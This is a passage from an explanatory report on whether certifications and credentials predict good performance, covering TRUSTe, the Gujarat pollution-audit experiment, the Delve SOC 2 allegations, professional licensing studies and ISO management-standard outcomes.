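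A certifier can therefore reject many bad sites and still leave the sites with its seal less trustworthy, on average, than those without it. If bad sites apply 4.5 times as often as good ones, it has to reject more than 78% of the bad applicants before the seal becomes a sign of a trustworthy site. Screening may also get harder as the seal becomes better known, because a seal that visitors trust is worth more to a dishonest site.

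### The reviews TRUSTe did not carry out

TRUSTe promised to recheck its members every year. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The agency also alleged that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, misrepresented itself as a non-profit by continuing to recertify sites whose privacy policies described it as one.

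The company settled in November 2014. It paid $200,000 and accepted a ban on misrepresenting its certification process or corporate status. It also had to report in more detail on its certification of services for children and keep records of that work for ten years.

TRUSTe did not admit wrongdoing. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* reported that TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, regretted that the company had not lived up to its own standards but described the problems as isolated. Babel said the missed reviews involved clients with multiyear contracts, and that TRUSTe had reviewed the vast majority of those clients every other year.

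This is plausible but incomplete. If TRUSTe had about 1,500 members throughout, as it did in January 2006, it owed roughly 10,000 reviews over the period and missed about a tenth of them. The FTC also did not show that the unreviewed sites had broken any rules. But a client on a long contract has already agreed to pay, so another review costs the certifier money and can only cause trouble with the client. The public could not tell which certified sites TRUSTe had reviewed in a given year.

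### An experiment with pollution auditors

Edelman's study shows how certification worked in one market where sites paid the certifier, but not how it would have worked under other rules. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants likely to cause heavy pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator. The system had many of the safeguards that certification relies on. Audit team members needed relevant degrees, and each team had to renew its certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could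 lose their certification.

The market still rewarded cheap, favourable reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate report on the same project. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors told the researchers that they had cut back or closed their auditing business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

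The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure pollution again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
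4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance, and found that the auditors had often understated pollution. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

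The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution, but their degrees and certification had not been enough to make them report it. Some false reporting continued under the new system, as auditors still reported too many plants as being just below the limit.

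Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

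The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came mainly from the plants that polluted most. These plants risked the most from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to almost 10% of the plants. Accurate audits might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

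The researchers also tested a simpler remedy: more frequent inspections by teams working for the regulator. Inspections more than doubled, and the regulator cited more plants for violations. But it did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties, and in a preliminary analysis, the extra inspections did not significantly reduce pollution.

### What the experiment could not separate

Plants in the experiment's new system got an assigned auditor, payment from a central fund, a higher fee and repeat measurements all at once, and the sample was too small to test these changes separately. The results therefore cannot show how much each change contributed, or whether having someone other than the audited company pay is enough to make audits honest.

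Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a central fund would not stop them from looking for a lenient one. Repeat measurements would do little to deter auditors as long as leniency brought them more work. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements. Without repeat measurements, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side.

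The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Pollution readings at plants in the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend and to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

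Credit ratings also hint that who pays affects the result. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This comes closer to isolating the effect of payment, though again nobody assigned payment at random.

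Researchers differ over how far the Gujarat results apply elsewhere. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, by J-PAL, the research centre behind the project, argues that the reforms, if adapted to each market, would probably have similar effects in other kinds of third-party audit. The journal article warns that the findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

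That caution is warranted for management systems. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder because two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether a company manages its security risks well, whereas an engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the chimney again. The law also required Gujarat's plants to accept an audit. A company that disliked the auditor assigned to it for a voluntary ISO certificate could give up the certificate or buy one from an unaccredited body.

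Cost is less of an obstacle. Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper audits added about $400 per plant per year and that the repeat measurements added another $180. They valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per plant, based on pollution charges in China and Colombia, but considered their estimates too uncertain to show that the reform had made society better off overall.

### The allegations against Delve

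Many software companies now prepare for security audits using a compliance platform, a service that provides template policies, collects evidence and often introduces an auditor. These introductions can make the conflict of interest worse. An auditor who is strict with one client normally risks losing only that client, but an auditor who gets most of their work through one platform could lose that work if the platform stops introducing clients.

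In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused one of these platforms, Delve, of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, claimed to work for one of its customers and to have investigated with people at several others after a spreadsheet linking to clients' audit reports leaked. The main allegations concerned SOC 2, the security report that an accounting firm signs:

- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and the audit firms approved them without real checks.
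- It gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that had never taken place.
- More than 99% of its clients over about six months went through one of two audit firms.

According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis of the leaked material found nearly identical standard text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The auditor's conclusions were word-for-word identical in all 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of time, and included a sentence with a missing word.

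Delve denied the claims. It said that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. It also denied steering customers to particular firms and said they could choose their own auditors.

Some repetition is normal because audit opinions follow a set form, and a typing error in a legitimate template can appear in many reports. Identical conclusions about hundreds of different companies are harder to explain. Similar wording alone cannot prove the most serious allegation, that someone wrote the conclusions before the auditors had seen the evidence.

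If DeepDelver's account is accurate, the customers also had reasons not to ask many questions. The writer's company negotiated the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included. It did not have time to rewrite the security policies, so it adopted them knowing they were inaccurate. The risk of a wrong report fell on the company's own customers.

Y Combinator, a start-up programme that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company in April. *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post from WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, reports that Delve's founders apologised to customers for the inconvenience and offered free repeat audits. It says they also accused a "malicious actor" of buying access under false pretences and taking internal data. It also reports that a class action naming Delve began in a federal court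 in California on 21 April. Neither Y Combinator's decision nor the lawsuit establishes that the allegations are true.

The accounting profession responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. The Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) points out that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The accountants who sign one must still follow professional standards, and other accountants review their work. In May the American Institute of CPAs issued new guidance for these reviewers. A firm's audits do not meet the standards if the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for different clients, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026).

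According to the guidance, looking at one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. A copied report can look sound until someone compares it with another. Where reviewers see signs of risk, such as unreasonably short timelines, they may now select several audits, often about five, from different partners at the firm and compare them. A customer who receives one report from one supplier cannot make that comparison. A firm that fails the review may have to change its quality controls or pay for outside reviews of its completed work.

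## Evidence on whether certified people do better work

The auditors in Gujarat had relevant degrees and worked in certified teams, but many still reported false pollution readings. Their credentials may have been associated with greater skill, but did not make them honest. Some of the most careful research on credentials and skill is about doctors, midwives, accountants, tradespeople and factory auditors rather than security staff.

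### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose a researcher finds that companies with certified security managers have fewer breaches. That could happen even if the certificate made no difference at all, as in this invented example:

| | Companies | With a certified manager | Breached each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 1,000 | 800 | 2% |
| Poorly funded | 1,000 | 200 | 8% |

Within each row, the breach rate is the same whether or not the manager is certified. But the 1,000 companies with certified managers have 32 breaches, compared with 68 among the 1,000 without. The certificate seems to halve the risk only because companies that spend more on security are more likely to have certified managers.

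The bias can also run the other way. Large banks attract more attacks than small shops and are probably more likely to require certified staff, so certification could appear to be associated with more breaches. The people also differ, since an ambitious analyst may be more eager to take the exam and would have done good work without it.

Whether an exam improves people's work or only identifies better workers matters more for some decisions than for others. An employer choosing between two applicants wants to know who will do better work, and may not care which of these the exam did. But if a government requires every security worker to be certified, the requirement will add costs without any benefit unless it improves people's work or keeps poor workers out.

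An experiment would separate these effects most cleanly. An employer could offer training and an exam to a random half of the staff who wanted them, then compare their later work with that of the staff who had to wait. A researcher could also compare candidates who scored just above an exam's cut score with those who scored just below it. Luck largely decides who passes among them, so the two groups should be very similar. This could work for the CISSP, because people who fail can stay in security jobs, but ISC2 would have to share the scores. The comparison would also miss any benefit of studying, since both groups had studied.

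Researchers can also compare states that introduce a licence with states that do not. Suppose errors fall by 5% in the first group and by 2% in the second. Researchers using a method called difference-in-differences would attribute the extra three percentage points to the licence. This assumes that errors would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups.

### A survey of security managers

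Ukpere and Brown (2018), in *Examining the Level of Educational Factors on Reducing Data Security Breaches*, used none of these designs. A survey company sent their questionnaire to 434 information security managers in Illinois, and 101 replied. The managers reported their own qualifications and how many breaches their organisations had suffered between 2012 and 2017. Ukpere and Brown then calculated how closely each qualification was correlated with breaches, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

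| Manager's background | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Level of formal education | 0.384 |
| Number of training programmes | 0.376 |
| Number of security certifications | 0.315 |
| Years of experience | 0.115 |

Ukpere and Brown concluded that all four help to reduce breaches. But the correlation for experience was not statistically significant, and it is unclear whether the other correlations indicate fewer breaches or more. The results table gives correlations with the "number" of breaches, so a positive figure would mean that managers with more certifications worked at organisations with more breaches. The text describes the same figures as correlations with the "reduction" in breaches, but does not explain how the study measured a reduction.

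Even if certifications did go with fewer breaches, a correlation of 0.315 would account for only about 10% of the variation between organisations. The analysis did not adjust for an organisation's size, industry or security budget. It also relied on managers to count their own breaches, and a skilled manager may detect some that a less skilled one would miss. The breaches may also have come first, if companies hired better-qualified managers after a breach.

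This survey therefore does not compare similar certified and uncertified staff, the comparison that was missing from the 2010 dispute over security certification. It also counted the CISSP together with other certifications. To evaluate the US Defense Department's certification rule, a researcher would need incident records from similar units that came under the rule at different times.

In a study of privacy credentials such as the CIPP, it would also be hard to choose which outcome to measure. A good privacy officer may encourage staff to report mistakes, which would increase the number of recorded incidents. Counting regulators' fines would avoid that problem, but most privacy officers probably never deal with one.

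### How many companies a better study would need

Serious breaches are rare enough that even a well-designed study would have to be very large. Suppose 5% of companies without certified managers have a breach each year, and certification would reduce this to 4%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level) and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of companies needed in each group is then approximately:

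n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.04, the result is 7.84 × 0.0859 ÷ 0.0001, or about 6,700 companies in each group. The table shows the number for other breach rates.

| Yearly breach rate without certification | Rate with certification | Companies needed in each group |
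|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 20% | 16% | 1,400 |

Following the same companies for five years would reduce the 6,700 to about 1,500 if breaches in different years were independent, though many managers would change jobs in that time. These numbers also assume that the researcher assigns certification at random and learns about every breach. A study that had to adjust for differences in size and budget would usually need more companies.

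A survey of 101 managers is too small to reliably detect even a halving of a 5% yearly breach rate. The lack of clear evidence that security certificates reduce breaches is therefore only weak evidence that they do not.

### Doctors' exam scores and patient deaths

Studies in medicine can be much larger, because hospitals treat millions of patients and record what happens to them. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital patients. It linked their scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam to 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

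The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for the patients' characteristics and the doctors' years of experience. The results therefore cannot simply reflect good hospitals hiring the doctors with the best scores. This is how patients of the top quarter of scorers fared compared with patients of the bottom quarter:

| Outcome | Average rate | Top quarter compared with bottom quarter |
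|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | 8.0% lower |
| Readmission within 7 days | 5.6% | 9.3% lower |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | 3.5% lower |
| Readmission within 30 days | 16.6% | No significant difference |

An 8% reduction from an average death rate of 3.5% is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. The estimate is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 3.1% to 13.0%, but a difference of this size would matter a lot to patients.

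Supervisors had also rated these doctors at the end of their hospital training, but the ratings were not linked to any of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors had a 2.7% higher death rate than patients of low-rated ones, a difference that could easily be chance. So the written exam helped predict patients' survival, but the ratings from people who had watched the doctors at work did not.

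The ratings may still capture something else patients care about. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, supervisors' ratings of professionalism and communication were associated with patients' later reports of their doctors' behaviour.

Gray and colleagues compared high scorers with low scorers, not certified doctors with uncertified ones, so their results do not show whether the pass mark is set correctly. They also do not show that studying for the exam saves lives, because doctors who score well may simply be better at reasoning through difficult cases. ABIM went beyond these results in *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), telling readers they could "draw a straight line" from good exam performance to good patient outcomes.

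ABIM owns the exam and employs Gray as a researcher, so it had an interest in the result. But ABIM does not control whether patients die, so this outcome is harder to skew than a survey of satisfied certificate holders.

A later study produced similar results for the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which tests doctors' knowledge continually. It covered more than 4,000 doctors and 260,000 hospital stays, according to ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025). Almanac, a publication on doctors' continuing education, reported that patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores had an 8% lower death rate within seven days and a 5% lower readmission rate than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. This gives some support to testing people again after they qualify. It provides less evidence about renewing a credential by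 recording hours of learning, as CISSP holders can, because the study measured what doctors knew, not how long they had spent on courses.

The American Board of Internal Medicine began issuing time-limited certificates in 1990. In 2013, *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues) still found no strong support in the literature for the assumption that certified or recertified internists had better patient outcomes.

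Individual doctors also account for only part of what happens to their patients. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality*, a study of the US medical licensing exams, attributed 12% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying to differences between hospitals and 5% to differences between doctors. An employer may affect a security analyst's results at least as much as a hospital affects a doctor's, since the analyst rarely controls the budget or decides which old systems to replace.

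### Licensing midwives

The doctors' scores show that an exam can identify people who do better work, but not whether requiring a credential improves outcomes. American midwifery laws provide unusually good evidence on that question.

In the early twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with a single doctor or midwife in charge. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) points out that the attendant therefore directly influenced whether the mother survived. In a modern hospital, many specialists share that influence, and most of them are already licensed.

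Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require midwives to be licensed. Anderson and colleagues compared changes in maternal deaths in places with and without these laws, and found that licensing reduced deaths by 7–8%. About 700 women died for every 100,000 births in the first decades of the century, so licensing prevented roughly 50 of those deaths. Infant deaths may also have fallen slightly.

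Deaths from other infections suggested that better hygiene did not explain the fall in maternal deaths. States passed these laws just as people were learning more about hygiene, so the researchers checked deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced.

The 7–8% is an average across laws with very different requirements. California, Washington and Wisconsin required midwives to graduate from a recognised school and pass an exam. Mississippi required no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence. The study supports licensing in this setting, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from exams.

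### An extra year of study for accountants

Accountants provide a contrast, because American states made an existing licence harder to get. Candidates for the Certified Public Accountant (CPA) licence already had to pass a national exam and usually needed 120 semester hours of college, or about four years. The profession's national institute wanted to raise this to 150 hours to "improve the overall quality of work performed by CPAs". Florida adopted the rule first, in 1983, and every other state eventually followed.

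Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used the different adoption dates to measure the rule's effect. The number of first-time exam takers fell by 15%. The rule deterred both strong candidates, who would have passed all four sections at one sitting, and weak ones, who would have failed all four. Losing the weak candidates did little to raise quality, since the exam would have kept them out anyway.

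Barrios then examined the online résumés of more than 23,000 CPAs in 11 states. Those who qualified under the rule did not get promoted faster, become partners sooner or stay longer at their firms than other CPAs. They left public accounting at about the same rate, and their job descriptions were no more complex.

Promotion is an imperfect measure of quality, because accountants can be promoted for being popular rather than careful. The data also come from online résumés, where people choose what to include. But the measure was sensitive enough to show that CPAs with master's degrees were promoted faster than those without, and it correlated with audit results at the state level. Barrios warns that the rule may have had benefits these data do not reflect.

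The rule's flexibility may explain the result. Candidates could earn the extra 30 hours through a master's degree, a second major or courses outside any degree, and most states did not require more accounting or business courses than before. A candidate could therefore spend another year at college without learning much more about auditing.

Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, found that the extra year caused a 13% greater decline in new candidates among minorities, and linked the difference partly to family income and the availability of financial aid.

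States have recently begun to let candidates skip the fifth year. In 2025 the profession's model law added a route requiring a bachelor's degree, two years of experience and the exam (Liger-Burton, 2025, *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*). The 150-hour routes remain and require one year of experience. By spring 2026, 38 states had introduced new routes (CFO Brew, *RIP 150-hour rule*), and by June only a few had yet to act (Hagy, 2026, *States overhaul 150-hour rule*). The mayor of Washington, D.C., signed a similar bill in August, subject to congressional review (Hagy, 2026, *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*).

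Because states again acted at different times, researchers can now repeat Barrios's comparison in reverse. The changes do not prove that the fifth year was useless, and a second year of work may not make anyone a better accountant either.

### Licences for home repairs

Customers do not always pay much attention to licences when they have other information. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied a large online platform where people hire tradespeople for home improvements. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to *Research*, an article in the construction magazine JLC. Customers responded more to a tradesperson's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence.

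Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing rules. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or with customers being more likely to use the platform again.

Customer reviews are a reasonable measure of whether a painter arrived on time and left the walls looking good. They are less useful for detecting dangerous wiring, which the customer may not discover for years. A licence that prevented a few house fires could be worthwhile even if it didn't change the average review.

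Security work is more like the wiring, because clients often cannot judge its quality. The results for home repairs therefore do not show that reviews could replace security credentials. However, those results do suggest that stricter requirements can raise prices, and that cost should be weighed against whatever the requirements achieve.

### Training and experience among factory auditors

Auditors' work is also hard to judge from outside, but researchers can compare what different auditors find in the same place. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors from one large company carried them out between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers followed their customers' rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety.

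The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time and adjusted for other differences, such as the number of auditors and whether the visit was a repeat audit. They found the following:

- Each additional course in auditing skills that the team's best-trained member had taken went with 0.14 more violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.
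- Teams with longer-serving members recorded more violations, but each further year made less difference.
- Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations.
- Audits that the supplier or its agent paid for recorded 8% fewer violations than audits that the buyer paid for.

The courses taught practical skills, such as how to interpret national labour laws and detect false payroll records. Teams that included someone with a graduate degree did not record significantly more violations, nor did teams with more training in the protocols of particular certification schemes, such as SA8000, a standard for working conditions.

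Team composition also mattered. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams recorded 7% more. Auditors told the researchers that many factories have mostly female workers, who speak more openly to women. An individual credential cannot reflect an advantage that depends on who else is on the team.

Finding more faults does not prove that an audit is better, because a strict auditor may record trivial faults that a sensible colleague would ignore. Nobody independently rechecked these factories, whereas engineering colleges did the rechecks in Gujarat. The company also did not assign training at random, so people who took more courses may already have been more diligent.

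The company said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, with at least one qualified lead auditor on each team. This would reduce the risk that managers skewed the results by sending their best-trained auditors to the worst factories. The results were also similar in an analysis based on the average training and experience at each local office.

### When a credential is likely to track performance

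What a requirement makes people learn seems to matter more than the time or effort it takes. Factory auditors' courses covered problems they would meet on their next visit, and the ABIM exam tests medical knowledge that a doctor may need that day, but the accountants' extra hours could be in almost any subject.

A credential should also correlate more strongly with results when its holder has more control over them. The findings on doctors are consistent with this, since differences in exam scores were associated with larger differences in deaths and readmissions at seven days than at thirty, by which time more people and events had affected the patient.

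The effect of a requirement also depends on what workers needed before it existed. Many states had required nothing of midwives, so a modest requirement could remove some dangerous practices. Accountants already needed a degree and a difficult exam, and the additional year seems to have achieved little. Requiring basic security training for staff who have had none is more like the midwives' case, while requiring another certificate from an experienced security engineer is more like the accountants'.

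In security, penetration testing is one of the easier jobs to study, because a tester either finds a weakness or does not. An employer could plant 40 known weaknesses in a test network and compare the shares that certified and uncertified testers found. If the two groups' true detection rates were 70% and 60%, the earlier formula gives about 350 attempts per group, or nine testers each looking for 40 weaknesses. A real study would need more testers, because someone who misses one weakness is likely to miss similar ones, but it would still be far smaller than a study of breaches at 13,400 companies. A security manager's work is much harder to test this way, since it is largely persuading people to spend money and change their habits.

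The same method could work for some AI audits. A developer could build a known defect into a model, such as a tendency to reject qualified job applicants from one group, and ask auditors with and without a credential to find it. The result would apply only to similar defects, and AI systems change quickly, so the developer would have to repeat the test with new models and new defects. Governance work, such as deciding whether a company should use the model at all, has no answer set in advance, so showing that people who pass a governance exam do better work would require a different kind of evidence.

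## Evidence on whether certified organisations perform better

Researchers who compare certified and uncertified companies have mostly studied outcomes that somebody already records, such as company closures, sales, workplace injuries and insurance claims. Product quality is harder to compare because nobody keeps a public record of, for example, whether a certified furniture maker's chairs break less often than other chairs.

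### ISO 9001 and nearly 1,000 Californian companies

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. A fair comparison required similar companies because those with higher sales and payrolls were more likely to adopt the standard, and those with more dangerous jobs were less likely to.

To find similar companies, Levine and Toffel used 143,580 yearly company records to estimate each company's chance of adopting the standard in a given year, known as its propensity score. They based the estimate on the company's industry and region, and on its sales, payroll, staff numbers, average pay, injuries and type of work over the previous two years. They then matched each adopter with a company that had a similar score but did not adopt, which gave them 471 matched pairs for most of the analysis.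 A typical adopter had about 25 employees.

Adopters were more likely to stay in business. Among the 1,244 companies in the survival analysis, their odds of surviving were about 17 times those of the other companies. Most companies in both groups survived, so the same model puts the difference in the chance of survival at only about 4.5 percentage points. The standard error implies that the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 56.

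Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

Companies close to bankruptcy are unlikely to spend money on certification, which could explain the result. Levine and Toffel therefore compared adopters with their matches on two credit ratings, one of which reflects how promptly a company pays its bills. The ratings were very similar in the year of adoption, so visible financial trouble is probably not the explanation. But credit ratings do not show an owner's plans, and someone who intends to retire and close a financially healthy workshop in two years has little reason to get it certified.

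The small fall in injuries is less certain. Before adoption, injury costs had risen by roughly 25% among adopters and fallen by about 4% among the companies matched with them. Levine and Toffel made 21 such comparisons, so one difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Even so, it could explain some of the fall, because companies that have just had a few bad years tend to improve afterwards, with or without a certificate.

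These results give the furniture maker a good reason to seek certification, but the retailer can learn little from them about the quality of the chairs, because Levine and Toffel did not measure defects, returns or customer complaints. Adopters may have sold more because their products improved, or because large customers would buy only from certified suppliers. In the second case, certified companies would have taken sales from others without improving what customers received.

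### Fewer injuries at certified workplaces

The outcome measured matches the standard's purpose more closely for OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like ISO 9001, OHSAS 18001 requires procedures rather than results, so a certified workplace does not have to reach any particular injury rate.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) tested whether certified workplaces in the United States were safer. It combined records from certification bodies with injury data that the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected between 1995 and 2016.

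Martin Cottam, chair of ISO's health and safety committee, described an earlier version of the study in LRQA's 2022 podcast *ISO 45001*. Ten certification bodies gave the researchers the names, addresses and certification dates of just over 1,300 workplaces. The Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private employers must reply by law. According to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, the main comparison included only about 300 certified workplaces. The others were presumably left out because the researchers needed injury figures from both before and after certification.

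Viswanathan and colleagues asked separately whether safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification and whether certification then made them safer. An invented example shows how the two effects combine:

| Injuries per workplace per year | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncertified workplace | 8 | 7.2 |
| Similar uncertified workplace | 5 | 4.5 |
| Certified workplace | 5 | 3.6 |

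Certification reduced workplace injuries by 20%. Certified workplaces had an average of 3.6 injuries afterwards, compared with 4.5 at similar uncertified workplaces. The average uncertified workplace had 7.2, but most of the difference between this figure and the certified workplaces' average existed before anyone was certified.

Safer workplaces were more likely to apply for certification. LRQA reports that each additional case of injury or illness reduced a workplace's odds of becoming certified within two years by 21%, and each case that involved lost working time reduced them by 36%.

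To estimate the effect of certification itself, Viswanathan and colleagues matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how their injuries changed. After certification, workplaces had 20% fewer cases of injury and illness than expected without it, and 24% fewer cases in which the worker had to change jobs or restrict their duties. In the earlier version, the estimate for the most severe cases was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

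A certified supplier's workplace is likely to be safer, which is useful to a buyer comparing two suppliers whether certification improved safety or safer companies were more likely to get certified. A company deciding whether to get certified should care only about how much certification would improve its safety.

BSI, which sells certification, overstated the findings when it said the research was able to "conclusively prove" the benefits of such a standard. Companies chose when to seek certification, and one that hires an energetic safety manager might get certified and buy safer machinery in the same year. The estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of the machinery. The injury figures also come from employers, which could bias the estimate in either direction. A company that wants to look safe may leave out minor injuries, while one with better procedures may record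 injuries it used to miss.

The finding that safer workplaces apply for certification may not hold everywhere. Cottam mentioned two smaller Spanish studies in which the organisations that sought certification had worse injury records than those that did not. One possible explanation is that dangerous industries have more reason to certify, while within each industry the safer workplaces tend to certify first. Comparing whole industries would then produce the opposite of what Viswanathan and colleagues found by comparing similar workplaces.

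Two other studies had similar findings to the American one. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, a study of manufacturers, found better safety, faster sales growth and higher profits after certification. *Enhancing OSH Performance* found that, among 100 organisations, those certified to ISO 45001 had lower injury rates and fewer deaths at work. On its own, the second result is weak evidence that certification improves safety, because organisations that were already safer may have been more likely to get certified.

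### Companies that hold the certificate but ignore the procedures

An average improvement of 20% could mean that every workplace improved a little, or that some improved a lot and others not at all. The second pattern would fit decoupling, the gap Power described between paperwork and daily practice.

Researchers found signs of decoupling among sites certified to ISO 14001, the standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment. On average, the certified sites did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Only the certified sites that carried out the standard's requirements well performed better than uncertified sites.

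Outsiders cannot tell how well a site follows its procedures, because careful and careless sites hold the same certificate. A buyer looking for suppliers that pollute less may have hoped to learn this from the certificate, but has to find it out for each supplier.

The result also does not prove that following ISO 14001 reduces pollution, because sites that carry out a standard carefully probably have capable managers, who might have reduced pollution without it. Reviewers of the wider research on ISO 14001 have complained that many studies use similar methods, reach predictably optimistic conclusions and cover only a few countries.

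Drawing on interviews, the management researcher Olivier Boiral compared ISO certification to studying for a degree. Some students want to learn the subject, while others want the qualification because employers ask for it, and both can pass. A company can update its records in the weeks before an audit, as a student can cram for an exam. If staff stop keeping the records once the auditors leave, the company has paid for the certificate and learned very little.

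Decoupling can happen without deceit. The furniture maker might write a sensible procedure for testing every batch of chairs, then skip some tests when a large order is late. Nobody decided to mislead the retailer, but the untested chairs are no safer than if the procedure did not exist. Managers may not know that tests were skipped, particularly if the supervisor signs the forms anyway.

If a third of certified companies follow their procedures and cut their injuries by 30%, while the rest change nothing, the average reduction is 10%, assuming they all started with the same number of injuries. Researchers running a small study could easily miss an effect of that size and conclude that the standard does not work, although it works well for the companies that follow it.

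### Security systems in American hospitals

Hospitals face a similar temptation with security products, since they can buy software and never set it up properly. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied whether this affected data breaches. Using data on more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, they distinguished "symbolic" adopters of security practices from "substantive" adopters, which had built the practices into their work.

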